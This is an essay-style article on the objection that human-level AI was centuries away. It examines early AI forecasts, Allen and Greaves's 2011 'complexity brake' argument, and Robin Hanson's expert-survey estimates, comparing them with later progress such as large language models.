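# The claim that human-level AI was centuries away, and how it fared

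## What the objection claimed

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Many of its founders hoped to build a machine with the full range of human mental ability, and from the early years a few people inside and outside the field worried that such a machine might escape its makers' control. Many AI researchers objected that nobody would build one for a very long time, perhaps centuries, so there was no need to worry about its dangers yet. The best-known version of this objection is a 2015 remark by Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, who compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

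In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) listed more than thirty arguments against worrying about AI. The first was this objection, which he labelled "Too Far" and described as the claim that superintelligent machines are hundreds or even thousands of years away and that working on their risks today wastes human and computing resources.

The objection combines a forecast that human-level AI is very far off, a claim that nobody can do productive work on its safety yet, and a conclusion that people may therefore set the worry aside. People usually state these together, but a person can hold any of them without the others.

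Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts a fairly long forecast but rejects the conclusion. In the NZ Herald he put the arrival of superintelligent machines within "my kid's lifetime", which comes to 70 or 80 years, but he was still worried. Michael Littman, another computer scientist, accepts both the forecast and the claim about usefulness. In Jeff Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he expects machines to be as smart as people at some point, but thinks this is very far off, both in years and in the conceptual work still to do. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes an earlier interview in which he compared designing specific safeguards to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He did not, however, object to raising awareness or scoping out possibilities.

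Littman's airbag argument rests on ignorance, which is compatible with any date for human-level AI. Someone could believe that human-level AI is ten years away and that no one can usefully prepare for it, and would then have good reason to be alarmed. Yampolskiy therefore lists "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" as a separate objection, and notes that some of the people who make it share the concern about superintelligence. Someone may also conclude that there is no need to worry without having any view about dates, because they think people can always switch off a misbehaving machine.

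Even if the forecast were right, the conclusion would not follow from it alone. Russell pointed out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the right time to start also depends on how long the preparation takes.

### What a distant date leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some people require a machine that could do any job, including manual work, while others require only one that reasons as well as an adult, so a system might meet one definition but not the other. Superintelligence means an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Sceptics and their critics often switch between AGI and superintelligence in mid-argument, although a person can expect the first and doubt that the second will follow.

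A person's timeline is their forecast of when AGI will arrive, best given as probabilities by date. The median is the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The early tail is the probability they give to AGI arriving well before then.

Suppose two people made forecasts in 2015, both with a median of 2100, but one gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2035 and the other gave 15%. If asked for a single year, both would have said 2100, and a journalist would have reported that they agreed. But the first thought AGI within twenty years was very unlikely, while the second thought it was nearly as likely as rolling a six with one die.

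A forecaster doesn't need much enthusiasm about AI to reach the higher figure. Someone who thought in 2015 that AGI had the same small chance of arriving every year, about 0.8%, would reach 50% in 2100 and pass 15% in 2035. To put the chance by 2035 at only 1% with the same median, a forecaster has to believe that something will hold AGI back for the first two decades, for instance that several discoveries must come one after another and that each will take years. That is a substantial claim about how research will go, and the objection is reassuring because of this claim far more than because of the median.

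### Early optimism and its failure

Anyone who doubted around 2010 that AGI was near could point to the field's history of overoptimistic forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of its founders and later a Nobel laureate in economics, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In a bolder forecast, his most quoted, he said that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Retellings often date this forecast to 1965, the year Simon published *The shape of automation for men and management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates it to 1960, in which case the twenty years ended in 1980.

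In context, the sentence is a little more modest than its reputation suggests. Simon distinguished what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as jobs that required flexibility in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it is not clear Simon had human-level AI in mind. That reading is perhaps too generous, because comparative advantage only determines who does which job. Simon's technical claim still covered all of them, and it was wrong on either dating.

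Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) looks worse in retellings than in the sources. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Other researchers told Darrach that this was perhaps wishful, and many said they would need 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997.

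Muehlhauser found several reasons to distrust the article. It opens with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. The line about three to eight years is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though people have often used it against him.

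Minsky's own published writing is more reliable evidence of his optimism. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, also became less optimistic. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

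Funders also lost patience. In 1966 a US government committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none soon would, and the government sharply cut its support for translation research. The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had sat on a panel with Minsky five years earlier. After hearing Minsky's bets on what computers would do, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" In 1973 James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reviewed the field for the Science Research Council and found that no part of it had yet had the promised impact. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. At about the same time DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding.

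A second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that reproduced the decisions of specialists in one narrow field. Sales and investment grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then that market collapsed too. Some researchers had feared a collapse and introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the enthusiasm, to warn their colleagues. Muehlhauser thinks this second wave was mostly about saleable products and hardly at all about human-level AI, so its failure is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts than the earlier one. Historians disagree about the first winter. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the Stanford robot, remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

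All this is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a near date. It is a much weaker reason to believe in a distant one. For a start, the famous optimists were few. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser examined, five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. When Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists taken in 1972, 27% of them expected machines at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group, in other words, was already pointing beyond 2022. (Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were.)

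A poor forecasting record also counts against long forecasts. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) called AI scientists' record at predicting progress "mixed at best" and concluded that surveys of their opinion deserve limited weight, whether they predict early or late arrival. In a notorious case of underestimating progress in physics, Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and by Russell's account Leo Szilard worked out how to release it the next day. Anyone who learned from Simon and Minsky's failed forecasts should have spread their probability over a wide range of dates, with a good deal of it on early ones.

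### Centuries, decades and never

Retellings of the objection conflate several claims that differ in content and in how they could be checked. If AGI is centuries away, it will arrive after everyone now alive has died, so nobody who makes that prediction will see it confirmed, though an early arrival would refute it at once. Other predictions are in decades. Russell's estimate of 70 or 80 years falls within the lifetimes of today's children, and he gave it as a reason for concern.

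The phrase "not in the foreseeable future" gives no date. Yampolskiy quotes Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, who judged the probability of a singularity, meaning a runaway growth of machine intelligence, to be "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", without saying how far ahead that was. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, set the limit at 25 years, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* criticized him for it. A listener may well take the phrase to mean centuries when the speaker meant 25 years.

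"Never" is a rarer claim, and people seldom make it outright. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came close in 1963. Considering what to do if machines grew smarter than people and started to take over, he said the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. He cited the low intelligence of the machines of the day and the difficulty of programming anything general. Half a century later, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report from the AI100 project, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, also combined a claim about timing with one about possibility. It sees "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell read the sentence as a declaration that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. That stretches it, because a race of superhuman robots is much more than a human-level machine, and the report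 says "probably".

Critics of the objection also group it with different arguments. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put three views under one heading: that superintelligence is centuries away, Ng's complaint that the future is too uncertain to plan for, and the view of Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that gradual progress would leave room to solve problems as they came up. Shah was describing how gradual the change would be, which he explicitly distinguished from calendar time.

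Some forecasters fit none of these categories. John McCarthy, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, told a reporter in 1977 that AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he believed would take "five to 500 years". One could fairly report that as either "centuries away" or "possibly by 1982", so nobody could have drawn much reassurance from it.

For each case, it matters which of these statements the person made, whether it was about AGI or superintelligence, and how much room they left for an early arrival. What they could have known at the time also matters, so the cases are in roughly chronological order, beginning with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2011.

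## Paul Allen's 2011 argument that understanding the mind would take the century

In October 2011 Allen and a colleague, Mark Greaves, published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who had predicted that machines would far exceed human intelligence by about 2045, a point he called the singularity. Kurzweil expected machines to match people by 2029, and had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that one would pass for human in conversation by then.

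Allen took the research seriously and paid for it, even though he expected it to take a long time. He founded a brain-research institute in Seattle in 2003 and later founded the AI institute that Etzioni headed. He and Greaves were responding to Kurzweil's hopes rather than trying to calm anyone's fears. Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity and hoped that people would copy their brains into machines and live forever, which Allen and Greaves thought premature. They explained why they expected a long wait, so their reasons can be checked before the date they predicted arrives.

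### From software to the complexity brake

Kurzweil based his forecast on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technology improves exponentially, as computing power per dollar had for decades. Allen and Greaves (2011) replied that this was an extrapolation from past rates, not a law of physics, and that such laws "will work until they don't".

Their main complaint was about software. Even if hardware kept to the trend, faster computers would only run the programs of 2011 faster. A singularity would need much smarter programs, and they argued that writing those "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They said science was "just scraping the surface" of this understanding.

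The argument depends on the claim that a science of the mind must come before human-level AI, so the date of human-level AI depends on how quickly that science advances. Allen and Greaves thought it advanced irregularly, with long stretches of slow laboratory work between unpredictable insights. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, lists their examples in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They include the discovery of long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons, and of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself.

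Allen and Greaves also expected the work to get harder as it went on, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. Allen told Forbes, in a remark repeated by Innovation Toronto, that engineering a brain is like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

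Allen and Greaves rejected two possible ways to reach human-level AI without first developing a science of the mind. One was to scan a brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts, they compared this to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, which would also require knowing how the parts work together. The other was to build an intelligent program without reference to the brain. They thought AI research was nowhere near this, and called its products "narrow, rigid, and brittle". A medical program could contain extensive knowledge about the human body and still be unable to work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

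### How much they denied

Allen and Greaves thought a singularity "might one day occur" but expected it to be "a very long time coming". They argued only against its arrival by 2045. They predicted in their last sentence that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near, but they gave no separate reasons for the extra 55 years. They also gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how likely they thought an early singularity was.

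Allen and Greaves also set no date for AGI. AI Impacts summarises their conclusion as "We will not have human-level AI by 2045", which is a stronger claim than they made. It is a fair reading of their reasoning, since the software they thought was missing is software with human abilities. But human-level AI might exist for years before anything resembling Kurzweil's singularity, a possibility they did not discuss.

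AI Impacts also found that they had not supported their claims about speed. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, researchers might still arrive by a given year. Suppose, for example, that research capacity doubles every two years and each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. The two effects cancel out, so researchers complete a level roughly every two years, or 17 levels between 2011 and 2045. If each level takes three times as much work as the last, they still complete one roughly every three years, or about 11 by 2045.

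Even a strong complexity brake can turn accelerating progress into steady progress without stopping it, though progress does slow if research capacity stops growing. Whether steady progress is enough depends on how many levels remain, which Allen and Greaves did not estimate. Their argument makes Kurzweil's date look less certain, but it does not show that understanding the mind would take until 2100.

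### Kurzweil's reply

A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had paraphrased the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without reading it. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer critics who thought that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated.

Kurzweil compared his law about exponential trends to the laws of thermodynamics. He argued that individual technology projects are unpredictable but the overall trend in price and capacity is smooth, just as nobody can predict where one gas molecule will go but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because the random motions of a huge number of gas molecules average out, whereas research projects share funders, suppliers and fashions, and can all stall at once, as much of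 AI research did in the 1970s. A smooth trend in the price of computing also would not show where the software would come from, which is what Allen and Greaves had asked.

Kurzweil had a better answer to Allen's complaint that such laws work until they don't. Engineers in the 1950s kept making vacuum tubes smaller until they could go no further. As they neared that limit, pressure to find a replacement grew, and computing kept improving with a different technology. The end of one method is therefore weak evidence that the broader trend will end.

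Kurzweil's other main reply was about how much detail of the brain anyone would have to understand. He took Allen to be claiming that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique, which he thought impossible. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, and describing each separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the genome, which contains the brain's design, holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information by his estimate. That is about ten million times less, so the design must be mostly repetition. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognising units, all built on similar lines.

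The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument a year earlier in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He granted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of brain cell, is also "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome does not specify the differences. He argued that a brain built from identical neurons would not work.

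Both men had a point, because they were describing different things. The genome describes a brain that grows and learns, and much of the detail in an adult brain comes from growth and experience. Kurzweil conceded that learning adds a lot of information, but said the same is true of AI systems. He passed over this quickly, though it was the most useful point in his reply. If a fairly short design can become very complicated by learning, engineers may only have to write the short design.

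The amount of detail needed also depends on the goal. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil traced his interest in the subject to the death of his father, whom he hoped to bring back. Recreating a particular person would require an immense amount of detail about that person, but a machine that can do what people do might need none of it. Because Kurzweil wanted both, he and his critics argued at length about brain tissue, although the forecast of AGI did not obviously depend on it.

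Kurzweil accepted part of Allen's premise. He said that researchers need to know in detail how individual types of neurons work, and denied that he wanted to simulate a brain "bottom up" without understanding it. He hoped this knowledge would speed up AI, though he noted that much of AI had progressed without it.

Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, rejected Allen's argument more clearly. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that the singularity "does not require understanding", since a scanner lets people model systems they cannot explain. He was right that a great deal of progress did not require understanding, but that progress did not come from scanning brains.

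### How the premises fared

Fifteen years later, the complexity brake seems to describe brain science reasonably well. In 2013 European governments launched the Human Brain Project, which aimed, according to Elizabeth Finkel of Cosmos magazine, to simulate a human brain in a computer within a decade. The project ended in 2023 without doing so.

Neuroscientists did learn a lot in that time. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers have reconstructed the wiring of a whole adult fruit-fly brain and of part of a mouse's visual cortex, which people had long thought impossible. They can record from about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years earlier, a doubling every four years or so. Progress in collecting data has been fast and exponential, much as Kurzweil expected, but it has not yet produced the theory of cognition that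 Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

Some researchers doubt that such a theory will ever come. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London asked leading neuroscientists whether anyone would ever understand the brain, and Julia Harris, a researcher there, said she could not see a point at which they could say they had. A contributor to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, compared people studying the brain to an armadillo trying to understand mathematics. If these doubts were justified and AGI had to wait for a full science of the mind, it would be delayed indefinitely.

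AI has advanced without the understanding of the mind that Allen thought it needed. The most capable AI systems since 2011 have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A language model starts with random numbers and predicts the next word in a piece of text. A standard procedure then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody programs in what a noun is, or what a person knows about balance. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a network trained this way that could translate, answer general-knowledge questions, do small sums and write simple programs. Its designers had no theory of cognition that would have let them predict these abilities, and researchers are still working out how such networks produce them.

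This also undermines Allen and Greaves's distinction between software and hardware. They were right that running the programs of 2011 on faster machines would not have been enough. But in a trained network, people write only the learning procedure, and computation produces the rest. Given enough data, more computing power produces a better program as well as a faster one. Forecasters who assumed that people would have to write intelligent software by hand had good reason to ignore the falling price of computation, but that price became one of the most important facts for the forecast once machines could learn most of the software.

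Allen and Greaves treated it as settled that understanding the mind had to come before human-level AI, although some evidence to the contrary was already available. Google had launched its translation service in 2006 with a system that learned from large collections of translated documents. It worked well enough for millions of people to use it, without any scientific account of how people understand language. It would have taken unusual foresight to see in 2011 how far this approach would go, but the service was enough to show that understanding might not have to come first.

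Neural networks borrowed from neuroscience, which one could cite in defense of the premise. The basic idea of an artificial neuron dates from the 1940s, and studies of the visual cortex inspired a design widely used in image recognition. But engineers had already adopted both ideas by 1980, and both are rough sketches of how some cells behave, far short of the deep understanding that Allen and Greaves said was necessary.

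A better defence is that the networks got their understanding from people. Roitblat (2025) argues that current models carry an "anthropogenic debt", because people supply the architecture, the training data and well-structured problems, leaving the machine only simple computations to perform. On his view, neither these models nor their foreseeable successors can reach AGI, partly because some problems require an insight that no available method can compute. He is right about the dependence. A model trained on human writing has copied the products of human thought, somewhat as a brain scan would copy its machinery. But this supports a different claim from Allen's. The networks needed a record of people thinking, which libraries and the internet already held. Whether they can eventually do without people is a separate question, and a theory of cognition may or may not matter there.

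A commenter on the LessWrong forum, replying to *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, suspected that by the time an AI could make the inference about the tightrope walker, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models have made inferences of this kind easily for years, so the example no longer shows a limit of AI, but that does not prove the commenter right. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not warrant assumptions about broad ability, and that errors alone do not show a lack of it. If so, the tightrope question is weaker evidence about broad ability than either Allen and Greaves or the commenter thought.

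The claim that understanding had to come before broad ability has therefore failed. The last part of the way to AGI could still need a scientific insight that nobody has, perhaps one about the human mind, and the success of training on data does not show that full human-level ability is near. The forecast also remains open. No singularity has happened, and Kurzweil still gives about 2045 as the date in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his sequel to the 2005 book. Allen and Greaves may still be right about 2045, but the claim that understanding must come first is no longer a good reason to expect it.

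## Robin Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was one of the few people who showed how they had worked out that human-level AI was centuries away. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA, and in August 2012 he returned to the field to present a paper at a conference on probability in AI. Hanson wrote in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that the talks made him think about how far the field had come in about twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go.

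Hanson guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, at least in the areas he knew, and that progress had not sped up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he put the same question to senior researchers he met at workshops, talks and private events, and collected about 15 answers. He asked them to judge their subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because he thought they would otherwise define it in hindsight by what had gone well.

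If a subfield covers a fraction *p* of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and continues at the same rate, it takes 20/*p* years in total, of which 20(1 − *p*)/*p* remain. An answer of 5% therefore means 400 years in total with 380 remaining, and an answer of 10% means 200 years with 180 remaining. Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable machine would probably take even longer, since it would need human-level ability in most of them.

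| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Implied years left | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language | 20% | 80 | Not given |
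| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | 380 | Not given |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | 380 | Faster |
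| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 | Not given |

Most answers fall between 5 and 10%, but at the extremes, one subfield had already passed human level and another had about four thousand years to go. Kautz agreed with Faltings that machines had matched people twenty years earlier at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Cardie and Kautz judged progress in language three years apart, and their answers imply waits that differ by a century.

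The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one respondent who noticed acceleration. That was correct when AI Impacts published the page in December 2014, but three more reported it afterwards, bringing the total to four of the nine who gave a view. All three said the speed-up had come only in the last few years. The people Hanson asked in 2012 were describing two decades that ended just as neural networks began to take over much of the field.

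### Why a larger survey gave 36 years

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) converts the answers Hanson collected into a median wait of 372 years from 2020. The median comes from Mitchell's answer of 5%. At 5% progress in 20 years, the whole path takes 400 years, and subtracting the 20 already spent and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. Applying the same arithmetic to 107 answers gives a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

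Much of the gap comes from differences in experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. In the 2016 survey, the median estimate was 142 years among the eight people with that much experience, 86 years among those with ten or more years, and 24 years among those with less than ten.

Acceleration could produce this pattern even if everyone answered accurately. Suppose a subfield covered 2% of the distance between 1996 and 2011 and another 8% by 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 would report 10% in twenty years, which leaves 180 years at that rate. One who started in 2011 would report slightly over 8% in five years, which leaves about 56. Two-thirds of the respondents in 2016 said that progress was speeding up. But AI Impacts also raised the possibility that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which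 explanation is right.

Experience doesn't explain the whole difference, since 142 years is still well short of 372. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, so it missed slower subjects such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which may matter for AGI. Hanson's sample was also small and haphazard. Open Philanthropy described it as people he "happened to ask about AI progress".

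The larger survey had problems too. Answers from respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole imply 32 years to human level, while answers from those who named a narrower area imply 44. The broad estimate should be the longer one, because AI can't reach human level across all of machine learning before it does so in the parts. Perhaps the respondents who took the broad view were more optimistic, or were measuring something else.

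### What "5% of the way" measures

Hanson's formula works only if progress is linear. Something that doubles every four years needs ten doublings, or forty years, to grow about a thousandfold. After twenty years it has grown 32-fold and covered 3% of the distance, so the formula predicts another 640 years instead of the correct 20. If progress is measured in doublings, it is halfway there after twenty years, and the formula gives the right date.

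Hanson's estimate depends on which scale the experts had in mind, and he didn't specify one. They could have been thinking of how well programs performed, how many of the necessary ideas people had found, or how much work remained. These measures can give very different percentages for the same subfield.

The question makes most sense on Hanson's own view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that minds are clever because they contain a great many tools, most of them fairly specialised. If that is right, researchers can estimate how many tools they have built and how many are missing. But if intelligence depends mostly on a few general methods instead, a field might look 5% finished until someone finds one of them.

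The extrapolation also assumes enormous growth in resources. Historically, the price of computation has fallen by a factor of ten about every 7.7 years, while the world economy has grown by about 3.5% a year. At those rates, people can afford roughly 800 times as much computation after twenty years. Hanson's experts were describing what researchers had achieved during a period of that kind of growth, so extending their answers for 372 years assumes that the growth continues for that long too.

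Over 372 years the two trends multiply the available computation by about 10⁵³. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a training run in 2392 could use 10⁷⁶. Even a conventional computer as efficient as physics allows could not do that many with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Yet evolution produced human intelligence with no more than that sunlight. Either human-level AI will need far less computation than this, or the growth will stop long before 2392, in which case the rate of progress from 1992 to 2012 is a poor guide to the later centuries. For the 142 years that the veterans' answers in the 2016 survey imply, the same calculation gives about 10⁴³ operations, which is extreme but less plainly absurd.

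A defender of the long estimate can reply, much as Allen and Greaves did in 2011, that computation was never the bottleneck, because nobody would know how to build AGI even with unlimited computation. That argument became harder to defend once training with more computation began to produce new abilities.

The evolution of the brain also suggests that AI could cover the last part of the distance to human level quickly. More than 99% of evolutionary history had passed before chimpanzees appeared, and a human brain is less than ten times the size of theirs. Yet most people would rate a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level.

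Hanson's answer, as he told AI Impacts, is that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in abilities such as imitation took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate knowledge through culture. He sees no sign here of one great secret of intelligence left to discover. He may be right, but on his account several modest improvements were enough to transform what the species could do, and an expert who scored each ability separately would have seen little change.

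### The early answers, rechecked

Mitchell's answer is the easiest to test because she had helped write Copycat, a well-known program that solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters. A typical puzzle asks what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. In the early 2020s, one critic of Hanson's method gave an OpenAI language model ten such puzzles, and it got nine right. At Mitchell's rate, the subfield should have advanced by less than 3% in the ten years after 2012. The result makes 3% look far too low, although ten letter puzzles are too narrow a test to prove that machines had reached human level at analogy-making in general.

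The estimate failed most clearly on language. Cardie's 20% was the highest figure anyone gave for a subfield still short of human level, and at that rate language processing would be about a third of the way to human level in 2026 and reach it in 2093. Kautz's later, lower figure would have put that date at 2196. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, agreed with Cardie in 2014, saying that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years but that answering deeper questions had far to go. By 2023 it was difficult to name a standard language task at which the best models did clearly worse than people.

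The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% true of something important in the video. Hanson thought this "pretty impressive", given how hard the problem was. Commercial AI models now routinely describe videos.

Other answers are hard to check. Shanahan's subject, knowledge representation, was in the early 1990s largely about writing down facts in a formal language that a program could reason with. Language models answer factual questions without anyone having done this for them. Under Hanson's rule, which judges a subject as people defined it at the time, knowledge representation may not have moved very far. But AI has gained much of the ability that the subject was supposed to provide. The rule guards against flattering hindsight, but it misses progress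 that bypasses a subfield.

Meese studies early vision in people, so his 5% may refer to how well scientists understand it rather than to progress in machines. Dollar's figure for robotic grasping, under 1%, might hold up better than the others. Robots have done well at grasping in simulation, but simulations leave out much of what makes real objects awkward to handle.

### Hanson's replies and later dates

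Hanson knew that researchers gave much shorter estimates, typically 40 or 50 years, when asked directly about human-level AI. He told AI Impacts that he trusted those answers less. He argued that people thinking about something distant and abstract tend to rely on simple theories and forget the messy details, whereas someone who has spent twenty years on a problem remembers everything that didn't work. He also pointed out that researchers gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs to machines, though the two questions ought to have similar answers.

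The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the direct answers, but it doesn't make the percentages reliable. Hanson himself said that experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay much the same, and that if they change, "then past experience is not relevant". Large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data look very much like such a change, and several of his respondents had begun to notice the acceleration by 2016.

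In the same interview, Hanson explained why he wasn't worried that AGI would arrive much sooner than his average estimate. If AGI came from a single discovery that could happen at any time, an average wait of two centuries would mean a chance of about 1 in 200 every year, or nearly 10% within twenty years. Hanson thought progress came in many small steps instead, so the actual wait would be close to the average. As evidence, he cited the history of innovation and the way citations are spread over many papers. This is a serious argument that a very early arrival was unlikely, but it only counts against sudden jumps. Many small steps can still add up to fast progress, in which case the average itself is wrong. Hanson also used his long estimate to argue that heavy spending on AI safety was premature.

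Hanson's other main reply is that he has seen this before. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an interview he gave after GPT-3 appeared, he recalled reading about startling new AI programs in 1983, when he was a graduate student. He concluded that machines would soon outthink people and left for Silicon Valley, but his prediction was wrong. He said that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how much further there is to go. In Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he described larger booms of interest and worry about every thirty years. He gave the view that AI will advance fast a better chance than the one in a thousand he allows for UFOs being alien craft, but was not sure how much better.

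But every alarm before a technology arrives is a false one. It matters more whether the new programs can do what the old ones could not, and in language they plainly can. Hanson prefers to track how much the economy pays for AI compared with human workers, a share he described as very low and rising very slowly. Spending is harder to fake than a demonstration, but it lags, since firms can take years to reorganise around a machine that already works.

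In the interview about smarter computers, Hanson gave a median date of roughly 2150, which is earlier than his survey implies, since answers of 5% and 10% in 2012 point to 2392 and 2192. He said he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years and that he would gladly bet on it. He had reached a similar date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), where he looked at economic growth since 10,000 BC and estimated that a much faster kind of growth might begin in about a century and a half.

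Hanson has since come to expect a long pause in innovation. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argued that innovation depends on the size of the economy, which will shrink once falling birth rates reduce the world's population. Assuming that the decline starts in thirty years, he calculated that the world has about 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation left, measured at the pace of a growing economy, before a pause that could last for centuries. He thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by then. He discussed the same span on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in February 2024.

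Hanson gave no new median in that essay or in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, where he put the start of the pause about forty years ahead and saw only "off chances" of human-level AI before then. But 2150 would fall well inside such a pause, when he says hardly anyone would be inventing anything. If he still thinks human-level AI is unlikely before the pause, his median should now be later than 2150, perhaps by centuries.

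## Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

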